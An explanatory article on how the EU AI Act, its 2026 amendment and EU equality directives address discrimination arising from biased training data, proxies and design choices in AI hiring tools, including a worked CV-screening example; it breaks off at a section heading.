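# The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and discrimination from biased training data

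## The AI Act and discrimination in EU law

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It bans a few uses of AI, attaches detailed duties to others and leaves most alone. Under one of those duties, anyone who develops an AI system for certain sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, must check whether the data used to build it contains bias that could lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

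Discrimination was illegal in the EU long before the Act, under equality directives and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those rules mostly take effect when someone who has missed out on a job or a flat complains. The Act's duties begin earlier, while developers are still building an AI system. How well the Act prevents discrimination therefore depends largely on whether discrimination arises at the points those duties cover.

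### A product-safety law with a second purpose

The first recital (a numbered paragraph of the preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out two aims: to improve the internal market and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The market comes first because the Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace diverging national rules with common ones so that goods and services can cross borders.

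Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that the Act is modelled on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules, which also governs toys and medical devices. Under this scheme, the legislature sets general requirements and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. Before selling a product, the maker has to show that it meets the requirements, through either a self-assessment or an outside assessor, depending on the product. A product that passes can circulate throughout the Union, and member states may not add their own restrictions unless the Act authorises them.

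Fundamental rights became more prominent in the Act only during the negotiations. According to Meding, the Commission's original drafts contained no explicit provisions on individual rights, and members of the European Parliament did not at first treat algorithmic discrimination as a priority. The final text combines product safety with rights protection, which do not fit together easily. A toy maker can check for sharp edges in the factory, but the maker of a hiring tool may not know who will apply for the job or how the employer will use the scores, and both affect whether the tool puts some group at a disadvantage.

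Some scholars had doubted that a general AI law was a good idea. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argued that uses of AI vary too much for one set of rules and recommended looking at each sector separately. The EU still adopted a single law, but it sorts AI systems largely by their use.

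### Risk tiers, providers and deployers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. At the top are nine practices that the Act prohibits. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the use of biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics. (A protected characteristic is a ground on which EU law forbids discrimination, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation.)

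High-risk AI systems are the tier below prohibited systems. They may go on the market, but only subject to the Act's main duties. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, for example as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and some systems that decide who gets public services. Meding cites a 2021 Commission estimate that between 5% and 15% of all AI systems would count as high-risk, a range that other scholars have questioned.

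At a lower level, some systems are subject only to transparency duties. For instance, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems have almost no obligations under the Act. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall outside the four levels and have their own chapter.

The high-risk tier matters most for discrimination. Meding searched the whole Act for the terms "discrimination", "fundamental right", "fairness" and "bias", and found that most of the relevant provisions concern high-risk systems.

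The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, which can be a public authority, uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A chain that builds such a tool for its own use is both.

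As a product law, the AI Act imposes most of its duties on providers. Under equality law, however, an applicant who brings a discrimination case will ordinarily bring it against the employer, which is usually only the deployer.

### Adoption and timetable

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and Council (2024) adopted it, the Parliament on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 21 May 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

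Different parts of the Act apply from different dates after its entry into force. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated by its research service in October 2026, gives 2 February 2025 for the original prohibitions and 2 August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models. Most of the remaining provisions followed on 2 August 2026.

The duties for listed high-risk uses should have been among them. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, the Act's first substantive amendment. The Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June; FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, dates its publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. The new dates are:

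- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit (previously 2 August 2026)
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027)

In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendment also widened the permission to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

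As of December 2026, the Act's central duties on bias do not yet apply, so a company can sell a CV-sorting tool in the EU without examining its training data in the way the Act will require. However, an employer who relies on that tool to reject applicants is already subject to equality law.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The key definitions appear in almost identical words in two directives that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2000. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, known as the Racial Equality Directive, covers racial and ethnic origin. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC*, the Employment Equality Directive, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A directive, unlike a regulation, requires member states to write its content into their national law.

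An employer discriminates directly by treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Suppose a hiring tool takes the applicant's sex as an input and gives a woman a lower score than a man with the same qualifications and experience. If the employer rejects her because of that score, it discriminates directly, even if nobody at the company wanted this result, because EU law does not require intent.

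Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless there is an objective justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that wants an AI system to pick out good employees, defined as those who are rarely late. Poorer people tend to live further from the city centre, so traffic jams and unreliable public transport make them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the system will tend to rank them lower, even when they outperform their colleagues in other respects. This can happen even if the system has no information about ethnic origin.

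An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary to achieve it. In the lateness example, the employer would have to explain why it needs punctual staff, show that selecting for punctuality serves that aim, and show that no less harmful method would work as well. A bakery that has to open at six in the morning might be able to show this, but an office with flexible hours probably would not.

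The outcome depends on all the circumstances of the case, so, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, it is not always clear in advance whether a practice is lawful. This is awkward for a provider that sells the same tool to the bakery and to the office, because one customer's use could be lawful and the other's unlawful even though the data and model are identical.

The directives contain no such general defence for direct discrimination, only specific exceptions. Member states may allow an employer to rely on a characteristic that is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, and they may permit measures that compensate for past disadvantage. The Employment Equality Directive treats age more leniently than the other grounds. Member states may permit even open differences of treatment by age if these serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive gives the example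 of a maximum recruitment age based on the training a post requires. Employers must also make reasonable accommodation for disabled people unless this would impose a disproportionate burden.

Discrimination can also be hard to prove, and few victims report it. A claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that it did not breach the law. National rules may allow statistics as evidence, but an applicant whom an automated system turns down usually sees only their own rejection and cannot know how the system treated everyone else. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), a review of how the two directives work in practice, cites surveys in which only 5% to 11% of victims reported discrimination to an institution. These figures cover discrimination of all kinds,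 and the rate may well be lower where people do not know that an algorithm was involved. They are a fairly strong argument for checking systems before anyone uses them.

### What the equality directives leave out

Two further directives, Directive 2006/54/EC on employment and Directive 2004/113/EC on goods and services, cover sex discrimination. The four main directives give some groups much wider protection than others.

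| Protected characteristic | Work and vocational training | School education | Goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Covered | Covered | Covered, including housing |
| Sex | Covered | Not covered | Covered, except media content and advertising |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The Racial Equality Directive also extends to social security and healthcare. The Employment Equality Directive does not, and it expressly excludes payments from state schemes. If a public agency's AI system wrongly marks down both ethnic minority and disabled applicants for a welfare benefit, the ethnic minority applicants can invoke the Racial Equality Directive, but the disabled applicants cannot invoke the Employment Equality Directive. Neither of the directives from 2000 covers differences of treatment based on nationality.

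These are minimum standards, so member states can go further. Some EU laws on particular sectors, such as the Consumer Credit Directive, also contain non-discrimination rules. But the gap has proved hard to close at EU level. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to extend protection on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond employment. It put the proposal on a withdrawal list in 2025 but then reversed that decision, and a spokesperson told Iraola Iribarren and Soler (2025), of Euronews, that the directive would "fill a major gap". Adoption requires unanimity in the Council. Reservations from three member states still blocked it at the end of 2025, according to EPR's *Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU fails to draft a new compromise on the text*.

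Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights is much broader. It prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, political opinion, property, disability, age or sexual orientation, among others, and is not confined to particular areas of life. Meding reads the list of grounds as closed, though the words "such as" suggest otherwise.

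The Charter is addressed to public bodies, and lawyers disagree about how far one private party can invoke it against another. Its right to non-discrimination is also not absolute, because Article 52 requires legislators and courts to weigh it against other rights and apply a proportionality test.

The Charter matters here because the Act's duty on data covers biases likely to harm fundamental rights as well as discrimination that EU law prohibits. On that wording, the provider of the benefits system would also have to look for bias against disabled applicants, even though the Employment Equality Directive gives them no claim.

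It is less certain how either body of law handles people who belong to several groups at once. A model that combines many inputs might disadvantage older women while treating women as a whole and older people as a whole reasonably well. Lawyers call this intersectional discrimination, and it is unclear whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises it as a distinct form of discrimination.

It is also somewhat unclear how the Act and equality law interact. Meding suggests that the Act could count as the more specific law, and so prevail over general rules on matters it covers. But in the preamble, the European Parliament and Council state that people's existing rights and remedies under EU law "remain unaffected and fully applicable". On the more natural reading, an employer could not answer a discrimination claim simply by showing that its hiring tool complied with the Act. The courts will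 have to decide.

### Bias, discrimination and fairness

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion between lawyers and engineers.

Bias is a technical property, a systematic skew in data, a model or its use that makes results worse for some group. The Act relies heavily on the word but does not define it. Meding uses a 2021 Commission definition, which describes bias as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. The word "unfair" adds a moral judgement to what looks like an engineering term.

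Discrimination, by contrast, is a legal finding that a court reaches by applying the tests above to a particular case. Fairness is an ideal, not a specific legal term, and people hold different versions of it. Some versions are moral and others are statistical, such as requiring a model to select the same share of applicants from every group. Satisfying one statistical version does not show that a system is lawful.

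A system can be biased without anyone breaking equality law. For example, a hiring tool might underrate people who apply late at night. If those people do not disproportionately share a protected characteristic, the directives do not protect them, even if the result is arbitrary.

A model can also lead to indirect discrimination without making errors. Even if the model in the lateness example predicted lateness perfectly for every ethnic group, an employer who used it to fill jobs where punctuality hardly matters could still be discriminating indirectly. A provider would not find this problem by checking the model for errors, because the problem lies in the decision to predict lateness.

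That decision comes at the very start of what developers call the design lifecycle, the stages of making and running an AI system:

1. defining the problem
2. collecting and labelling data
3. choosing and training the model
4. testing
5. use and monitoring

Providers generally control the work up to and including testing, and deployers control day-to-day use, but the boundary is not always clear. For example, a vendor of hiring software might define what counts as a good employee itself or let each customer decide.

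## Where discrimination enters the making of an AI system

Meding notes that researchers observed discrimination by computer systems in admissions as early as the 1980s. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and design decisions. Emergent bias appears only once people use a system, for example on a population its designers did not have in mind.

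These categories cover the whole design lifecycle, but they are too general to show a developer where to look. Later accounts are more specific and mostly concern machine learning, in which a computer derives a decision rule from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. They differ on how much of the problem lies in those examples. This difference matters because the Act's most explicit duty on bias concerns data.

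### Five mechanisms

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an influential account from American law, Barocas and Selbst identified five ways in which the process of building a model can lead to discrimination. They explained these with hiring examples in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which they prepared jointly for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

The process starts with the target variable, which is what the model will predict. An employer may want "good" employees but has to choose something measurable, such as sales, length of service or punctuality. Reasonable people can disagree about the right measure, and each one may affect protected groups differently. Barocas and Selbst conclude that designers can avoid these effects only if they consider them at the outset.

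Training data can then bias the model in two ways. One is label bias, a systematic error against one group in the outcomes that the model learns to predict. If managers have underrated disabled employees who performed as well as their colleagues, the model will learn to predict worse performance for disabled employees. The other is underrepresentation, where a group's share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system will assess. If an employer has had only a few older employees in some role, and those who excelled had different backgrounds from their successful younger colleagues, the model will mostly learn to favour the backgrounds of the successful younger employees.

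Feature selection is the choice of which facts about each person the model receives. A set of features may be detailed enough to assess most people but too crude for a minority. For instance, employers give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, though it may be a poor measure of job skills. If members of a protected group attend prestigious universities less often, employers will overlook capable applicants from that group more often. Better information may exist, but it costs more to obtain than the name of a university.

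A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that reveals a protected characteristic. Barocas and Selbst describe how Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would leave. Because ethnic groups often live in different neighbourhoods, distance can also reveal ethnicity. Evolv dropped the feature for this reason, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected characteristic before it becomes worrying, or how useful the feature must be to justify keeping it.

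Finally, an employer could deliberately choose innocent-looking features because they track a protected group, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. They thought this would be rare because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from disguising it this way. Building a model has become much cheaper since they wrote, which weakens the argument somewhat, but unintentional discrimination still seems likely to be the larger problem.

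Of the five mechanisms, only biased training data is a defect in the data in the ordinary sense. People choose the target and the features, and a proxy can be an accurate record.

### Accurate data about an unequal world

Barocas and Selbst also sort these problems by the quality of the resulting model. A model trained on tainted or skewed examples is "not good enough" because it makes inaccurate predictions about people. A model that relies on a proxy may be "too good", in that its predictions are accurate but differ between groups because the trait the employer wants is unevenly distributed in society.

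*Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (Hacker, 2018) develops a similar division for EU law, between biased training and "unequal ground truth". The ground truth is the set of facts that a model is meant to predict. When it is unequal, the data are accurate but record a real difference between groups.

Both normally amount to indirect discrimination, so the legal outcome depends on whether the employer can justify the disadvantage. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) argues that a disadvantage caused by biased training is hard to justify, because decision-makers must bear reasonable costs to avoid such training. An employer also loses little by correcting the data. Removing biased training data generally makes a model more accurate, as Hacker points out in a summary of the 2018 article.

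When the ground truth differs between groups, removing the disparity makes the model less accurate, so the employer can argue that removing it would defeat a legitimate aim. Hacker and colleagues read the Court of Justice's judgments in *Jenkins* and *Bilka-Kaufhaus* as suggesting that a disparity is easier to justify when it reflects a real difference relevant to the decision. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a company had excluded part-time staff, who were disproportionately women, from its pension scheme. The Court allowed the company to try to justify the exclusion with objective reasons unrelated to sex.

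A case can count as biased modelling even when the records are accurate. In the slides for *Discrimination and AI*, Hacker (2022) lists wrong labels, poor choices of features or target, and unrepresentative samples as sources of biased modelling. He puts a British pandemic aid scheme in this category because it based payments on average past profits, including periods of maternity leave. The profit figures were correct, but they understated what women who had taken leave normally earned. The High Court, however, found no discrimination.

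How much weight an accurate record of inequality deserves is also debatable when the inequality is unjust. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of an employer that sets new recruits' pay by their previous salaries. Even if the salary data are accurate, the practice could be indirect discrimination because it tends to perpetuate the gender pay gap. In their view, the ban on indirect discrimination obliges decision-makers, to some extent, to take account of an unjust status quo. This is compatible with Hacker's position, since he claims only that justification becomes easier, but it means that the accuracy of the data is not a complete defence.

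The two situations are also hard to tell apart in practice. An employer can point to the model's apparent accuracy, and the applicant must then, in Hacker's phrase, "prove the model wrong". To do so, the applicant needs access to the data and the model, which under the *Meister* judgment applicants generally cannot demand on mere suspicion.

The provider has the data but may not know whether they are biased. Suppose that women in a company's records have lower performance ratings. To find out whether they performed worse or had prejudiced managers, the provider would need a measure of performance that those managers did not influence, and there may not be one. The company also has no performance records for applicants it rejected. The slides for *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), by Barocas, add that nobody knows how a person would have performed under different, non-discriminatory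 circumstances. So a duty to examine data for bias can require a judgement that the data alone do not support.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not work

Removing sex or ethnicity from the training data usually does not prevent discrimination. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications applied to a company, which hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. A developer deletes the column for sex and trains a model on these decisions. Another column records whether each applicant has ever taken a career break, as 400 of the women and 50 of the men have. The company ignored career breaks, so within each sex it hired people with and without them at the same rate.

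| | Women | Men | Total hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 40 hired of 400 | 10 hired of 50 | 50 of 450 | 11% |
| No career break | 60 hired of 600 | 190 hired of 950 | 250 of 1,550 | 16% |

Career breaks now predict rejection because more women than men have taken them, even though the breaks never caused any rejections. The model therefore gives a lower score to anyone who has taken one. If the company interviews only the higher-scoring applicants, it interviews 95% of the men and 60% of the women.

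Here, deletion narrows the gap between the average scores of men and women from ten percentage points to less than two, because a career break is a weak clue to a person's sex. But a CV contains many clues, including names, hobbies, schools, job titles and turns of phrase. The more reliably these clues together reveal sex, the closer the gap comes to the original ten points.

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues write in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that if the target is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. Avoiding this requires changing the target, correcting the labels or accepting a model that predicts the existing labels less accurately.

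A developer cannot simply delete the proxies for protected characteristics either, because many of them also carry legitimate information, as a job title does, and others are hard to recognise. *Analysing the EU AI Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) mentions typing speed, musical taste and the apps on a person's phone as possible indicators of characteristics such as age or cultural background.

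Cofone describes a paradox in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*. A developer must ignore a protected characteristic to avoid treating people differently because of it, but must take it into account to avoid unequal effects. Cofone recommends altering the training data to correct for bias instead of blocking the characteristic.

### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

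A feature can reveal a protected characteristic without affecting anyone's score. Weerts and colleagues therefore distinguish proxy capacity (how well a feature reveals the characteristic) from proxy use (how far the model relies on it). For example, a photograph of a face may reveal skin colour, but not every facial recognition system uses that information to disadvantage anyone.

A variable's capacity to act as a proxy can be easy to miss. Weerts and colleagues looked for proxies in the Adult dataset, which contains records on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and is often used to test models. They used a measure of association that runs from 0, when two variables are unrelated, to 1, when they are interchangeable. The variable for a person's relationship to the head of the household had the strongest association with sex, but it scored only 0.271. Yet two of its values are "husband"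 and "wife", which identify a person's sex almost perfectly. A provider that looked only at the overall score might have concluded that the data contained no serious proxy.

Using a proxy is usually indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify. However, the Court of Justice treats some features as inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, and using one of these is direct discrimination. Pregnancy is the standard example. In such cases the employer cannot rely on the general defence of justification, even if the feature makes predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats*, the Court ruled out using sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

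Courts have not drawn a clear boundary between direct and indirect discrimination. British judges have asked whether everyone disadvantaged by a criterion has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination because the only people aged 60 to 64 who had to pay were men.

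The Court of Justice has gone somewhat further. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct discrimination because some religions require such signs, even though a person might also wear one for political reasons. But correlation alone is not enough for direct discrimination. The 2023 paper by Weerts and colleagues cites *Kalliri*, in which the Court treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits as indirect discrimination because it excluded far more women than men.

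On either approach, the career break above would probably lead to indirect discrimination, since men take career breaks too. Combinations of features are harder to classify. Weerts and colleagues imagine a former boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. Neither attending the school nor being over a certain age reveals a person's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is male. A model with hundreds of features could contain many such combinations without its developer knowing. If one of them significantly influenced a rejection, the applicant could argue that the rejection was direct discrimination, but nobody yet knows how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

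### Data or design?

Some scholars argue that regulators concentrate too heavily on data. Meding stresses that bias also comes from design decisions and imbalances of power. Kgomosotho likewise points to the algorithm's design, the choice of objective and the context in which people use the system.

The argument is clearest for the target variable, as in the lateness example. But later choices matter too, as two more invented examples show.

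Developers often choose between models by their average accuracy. Suppose two models are trained on the same data, in which a minority makes up 10% of the people. Model A is right about 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority, and model B is right about 90% of both. Model A's overall accuracy is 91.5% and model B's is 90%, so a developer who compares only the averages will choose model A, even though it is wrong about 40% of the minority.

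The second example concerns the threshold, the score an applicant needs to reach the next round. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve of the same width, but men's are a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) A threshold that admits 40% of men admits about 31% of women. If the employer raises it until only 5% of men pass, about 3% of women do. Women's chance of passing falls from roughly three quarters of men's to under three fifths, though neither the data nor the model has changed.

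Defenders of a focus on data can reply that these choices do harm only because of an existing disparity. If men's and women's scores had the same distribution, any single threshold would pass the same share of each. Barocas and Selbst themselves write that an algorithm "is only as good as the data it works with". Falelakis, Dimara and Anagnostopoulos (2026) want regulators to look at the whole lifecycle, but in *Systemic Data Bias in Real-World AI Systems* they still trace bias in hiring tools primarily to historical and representational distortions in the training data.

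This reply may well be right about where disparities usually begin, but it does not settle who should have prevented the harm. A court hearing a claim of indirect discrimination could treat choosing model B or lowering the threshold as a less harmful method. An employer could hardly defend itself by saying that the disparity started in the data if the employer could easily have avoided making it worse.

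The two sides also do not always mean the same thing by "data". Developers of healthcare tools have sometimes used the cost of a patient's past treatment to estimate how ill the patient is, which underestimates the needs of people with poor access to care. Falelakis and colleagues list this as a source of data bias, whereas Hacker classifies the problem with health tools as one of feature or target selection. The claim that most harm traces to data therefore depends partly on who classifies the harm. Experiments that change the data and the design separately are better evidence than these classifications.

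### Accounts that follow the whole lifecycle

Recent legal accounts focus less on finding a single point of entry for discrimination. Kgomosotho reads the Act as recognising risks from the training data, the design of the algorithm, and the way people deploy and use the system. But Kgomosotho also argues that the deeper problem is that machine learning works by finding correlations and cannot understand why the law forbids some of them, so it will keep finding proxies for protected characteristics even in clean and representative data. A human employer, by contrast, can understand that a ban on considering sex also covers obvious substitutes for it.

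Better data will not remove every proxy, as unequal ground truth shows. The contrast with humans is less convincing, because human decision-makers have long used proxies too, knowingly and unknowingly. The ban on indirect discrimination exists largely because forbidding the open use of sex or ethnicity was not enough. It applies to the effects of a decision, regardless of what the decision-maker understands.

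Falelakis and colleagues focus on how bias moves from one stage to the next. They use "data bias" for distortions from collecting, selecting and labelling data, "algorithmic bias" for the effects of design choices such as objectives and evaluation metrics, and "AI bias" for the bias people can observe once the system is in use. A distortion in the data can grow during training, go unnoticed in testing because developers look at average performance, and then shape the data for the next version. If a hiring tool rejects most applicants from some group, the company will have few successful employees from that group to learn from later. Falelakis and colleagues illustrate this with five sectors, including hiring and credit, but they do not measure how much each stage contributes, so their analysis is better evidence that the stages interact than that any one of them matters most.

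Davis and Schwemer's *All is (Not) Fair in EU AI Law* (abstract on Legal Theory Blog, 2026) divides the lifecycle into design, development, deployment and redress. The more technical accounts leave out redress, meaning what a person can do after a harmful decision. A company is more likely to go on discriminating if nobody can discover or challenge what it does, even though bias does not enter the model at this stage. Davis and Schwemer also find that the Act mentions fairness in its recitals but does not require AI systems or the companies responsible for them to be fair. The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final text left it out.

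The EU legislature has moved some way towards the lifecycle view. In Recital 9 of Regulation 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, it accepts that bias can also result from deployers' actions. Providers cannot detect such bias by checking their training data, because it comes from decisions deployers make later.

### A CV-screening tool from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a software firm builds a tool to rank applicants for management jobs at a chain of shops. It trains the tool on ten years of CVs and the chain's hiring decisions. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Courts have decided few cases of this kind, so the legal labels below are the most likely ones, not settled law.

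The first mistake is in choosing what to predict, before anyone opens the data. The chain wants good managers, but the firm builds a model that predicts whom the chain would have hired, because the records contain past hiring decisions. If the chain's hiring habits put women at a disadvantage, this choice leads to indirect discrimination. The chain would struggle to justify it, since resemblance to past hires is a poor measure of ability. The firm could predict attendance instead, but if it counted absence due to pregnancy as poor attendance, a rejected woman could argue that this was direct discrimination.

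Training data can also carry past discrimination into a model. Suppose the chain's managers often passed over women who were as well qualified as the men they hired. Those decisions were direct discrimination if the women's sex influenced them, even subconsciously. When the model repeats the pattern through features that look neutral, most scholars would call it indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues note that the case law on subconscious bias offers no clear test for machines, so a claim of direct discrimination may still be possible.

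The chain also recruited mainly from a few universities with hardly any students from ethnic minorities. The model therefore has too few examples to assess applicants from these minorities well. If this puts them at a disadvantage, it is again indirect discrimination. According to Hacker and colleagues' analysis, the chain will find this hard to justify if better data were available at a reasonable cost.

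Before training, the firm deletes the column for sex. If the firm had kept it and the model had marked women down for being women, this would have been direct discrimination. Without the column, the model marks down career breaks and part-time work instead, which is probably indirect discrimination. It may also learn to penalise membership of an association that admits only women. Such membership is much closer to being inextricably linked to sex, and a court could well treat its use as direct discrimination. In that case the firm could not justify penalising membership, though it could still try to justify penalising career breaks. If someone at the firm had picked these features in order to exclude women, that would be masking, which Hacker and colleagues class as direct discrimination.

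The firm then tests the model on some of the chain's records that it had set aside, and the model performs very well. This only shows that the model reproduces the chain's past decisions, including the prejudiced ones. As Barocas observes, models trained on tainted examples look good on standard tests because the tests use those examples as the correct answers. A poor test does not disadvantage anyone by itself, so it is not a separate act of discrimination, but the firm has missed its best chance to find the problem before the sale.

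After buying the tool, the chain decides to interview only the top 5% of applicants. If this excludes women disproportionately, the high threshold adds to the indirect discrimination. The chain can say that it has limited time for interviews, but a court would ask whether it could have managed with a lower threshold and a quick human review. If the chain instead set a higher threshold for women than for men, it would be discriminating directly.

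The chain's recruiters can also discriminate with a tool that works well. Suppose they give low-scoring men a second look but not low-scoring women. This is direct discrimination by the recruiters, and no one could have predicted it from the training data. The chain later uses the tool to fill warehouse jobs, for which the firm never tested it, and sends its new hiring decisions back to the firm for retraining. If the tool underrates some group of warehouse applicants, the result is likely to be indirect discrimination, and the next version will learn from those decisions.

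A rejected applicant cannot tell whether the cause was the target, the old hiring decisions, her career break, the threshold or a recruiter, though the cause may determine whether the chain can justify rejecting her. The chain may not know the cause either, because the software firm made several of the choices involved.

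## What the Act requires of training data

Article 10 is the Act's main provision on data. Once it applies, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to run a series of checks on their data and document the results before they sell the systems. The software firm in the CV-screening example would have found several of its mistakes this way, but not all.

### Which systems and which data

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains Article 10 as amended in July 2026. The article's first paragraph covers high-risk systems whose developers train a model with data, and the Act defines three kinds of data. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. They use validation data to evaluate the trained model and adjust settings that it does not learn. They use testing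 data to check independently, before the product goes on sale, that the system performs as expected. Any of these data that the provider uses must meet the criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4.

The CVs that an employer feeds into the finished tool are a fourth kind of data, which the Act calls input data. Article 10 does not cover them.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the permission to process sensitive data for bias correction from paragraph 5 to a new Article 4a but did not change paragraphs 2 to 4.

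Some high-risk systems, such as those that reason from rules written by specialists, do not learn from data. Under Article 10(6), only the testing data for such a system have to meet the criteria. Suppose a benefits agency's experts write rules for spotting suspicious claims, based on their experience of past investigations. If they used to investigate immigrant families more often than others, their rules may well be skewed in the same way. The provider would have to examine the cases on which it tests the rules, but not the old case files. The test cases would reveal the skew only if they did not come from the same investigations.

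Article 10 is also hard to apply to a hiring tool built on a large language model that another company trained. The tool's provider may never see the model's training data, and the Act does not specify whether the provider's duty under Article 10 covers that data. Under Article 25(4), as amended, the provider and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This gives the provider grounds to ask questions, but nobody can check such a model's training data record by record.

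### What a provider has to examine and record

Article 10(2) lists eight matters that a provider's procedures for choosing, preparing and checking data (its "data governance") must cover. The table applies them to the firm that trained a CV-screening tool on a retail chain's past hiring decisions. The Act gives only the general headings, so the examples are illustrative.

| Point in Article 10(2) | What the firm might do and record | Where discrimination could enter |
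|---|---|---|
| (a) Design choices | Explain why it trains on past hiring decisions and which parts of a CV it uses | Target variable, feature selection |
| (b) Collection and origin of data | Note that most CVs came from graduates of a few universities, and why the chain first collected them | Underrepresentation |
| (c) Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Note who labelled the applications, on what instructions, and which CVs it discarded | Label bias, underrepresentation |
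| (d) Assumptions about what the data measure | State that it treats a past hiring decision as a measure of management ability | Target variable, label bias |
| (e) Availability, quantity and suitability | Count the usable CVs from each group and judge whether they are enough | Underrepresentation |
| (f) Examination for possible biases | Compare past hiring rates and look for features that reveal sex or ethnic origin | Label bias, underrepresentation, proxies, feedback |
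| (g) Measures against those biases | Correct labels, collect more CVs or remove a feature, then check the effect | The same as for (f) |
| (h) Data gaps | Note that it has no performance records for rejected applicants, and how it might make up for this | Label bias |

Only points (f) and (g) mention bias, so Meding does not analyse the others in detail. Neither does Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student thesis that draws on a legal commentary by Katerina Yordanova. Although the other points contain no explicit rule on discrimination, point (d) would require the firm to write down the assumption behind its first mistake, that past hiring decisions measure ability. A colleague or an inspector could then challenge it. However, point (d) includes no test of whether an assumption is reasonable, so the firm could record a poor one and carry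 on.

The phrase "relevant design choices" in point (a) is ambiguous. It could cover only choices about data, or every choice about the system's design, such as the type of model and the threshold for an interview. The narrower reading is more natural because the sentence concerns practices for data sets. Both readings cover the choice of target variable, because it is a column in the training data. Probably only the broader reading covers the choice between two models trained on the same data.

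Point (c) may be more useful than it looks. Kgomosotho observes that data cleaners often filter out unusual records and that labellers bring their own biases to the work. A refugee whose foreign degree fits none of the categories on a form could easily disappear from the data at this stage. The firm would notice this if it broke down the discarded CVs by group.

The firm must include its bias tests in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. Authorities can inspect this documentation, but Article 11 does not give rejected applicants access to it. According to Recital 67, providers can meet the data requirements with the help of outside firms that offer certified compliance services.

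### Examining data for bias and acting on it

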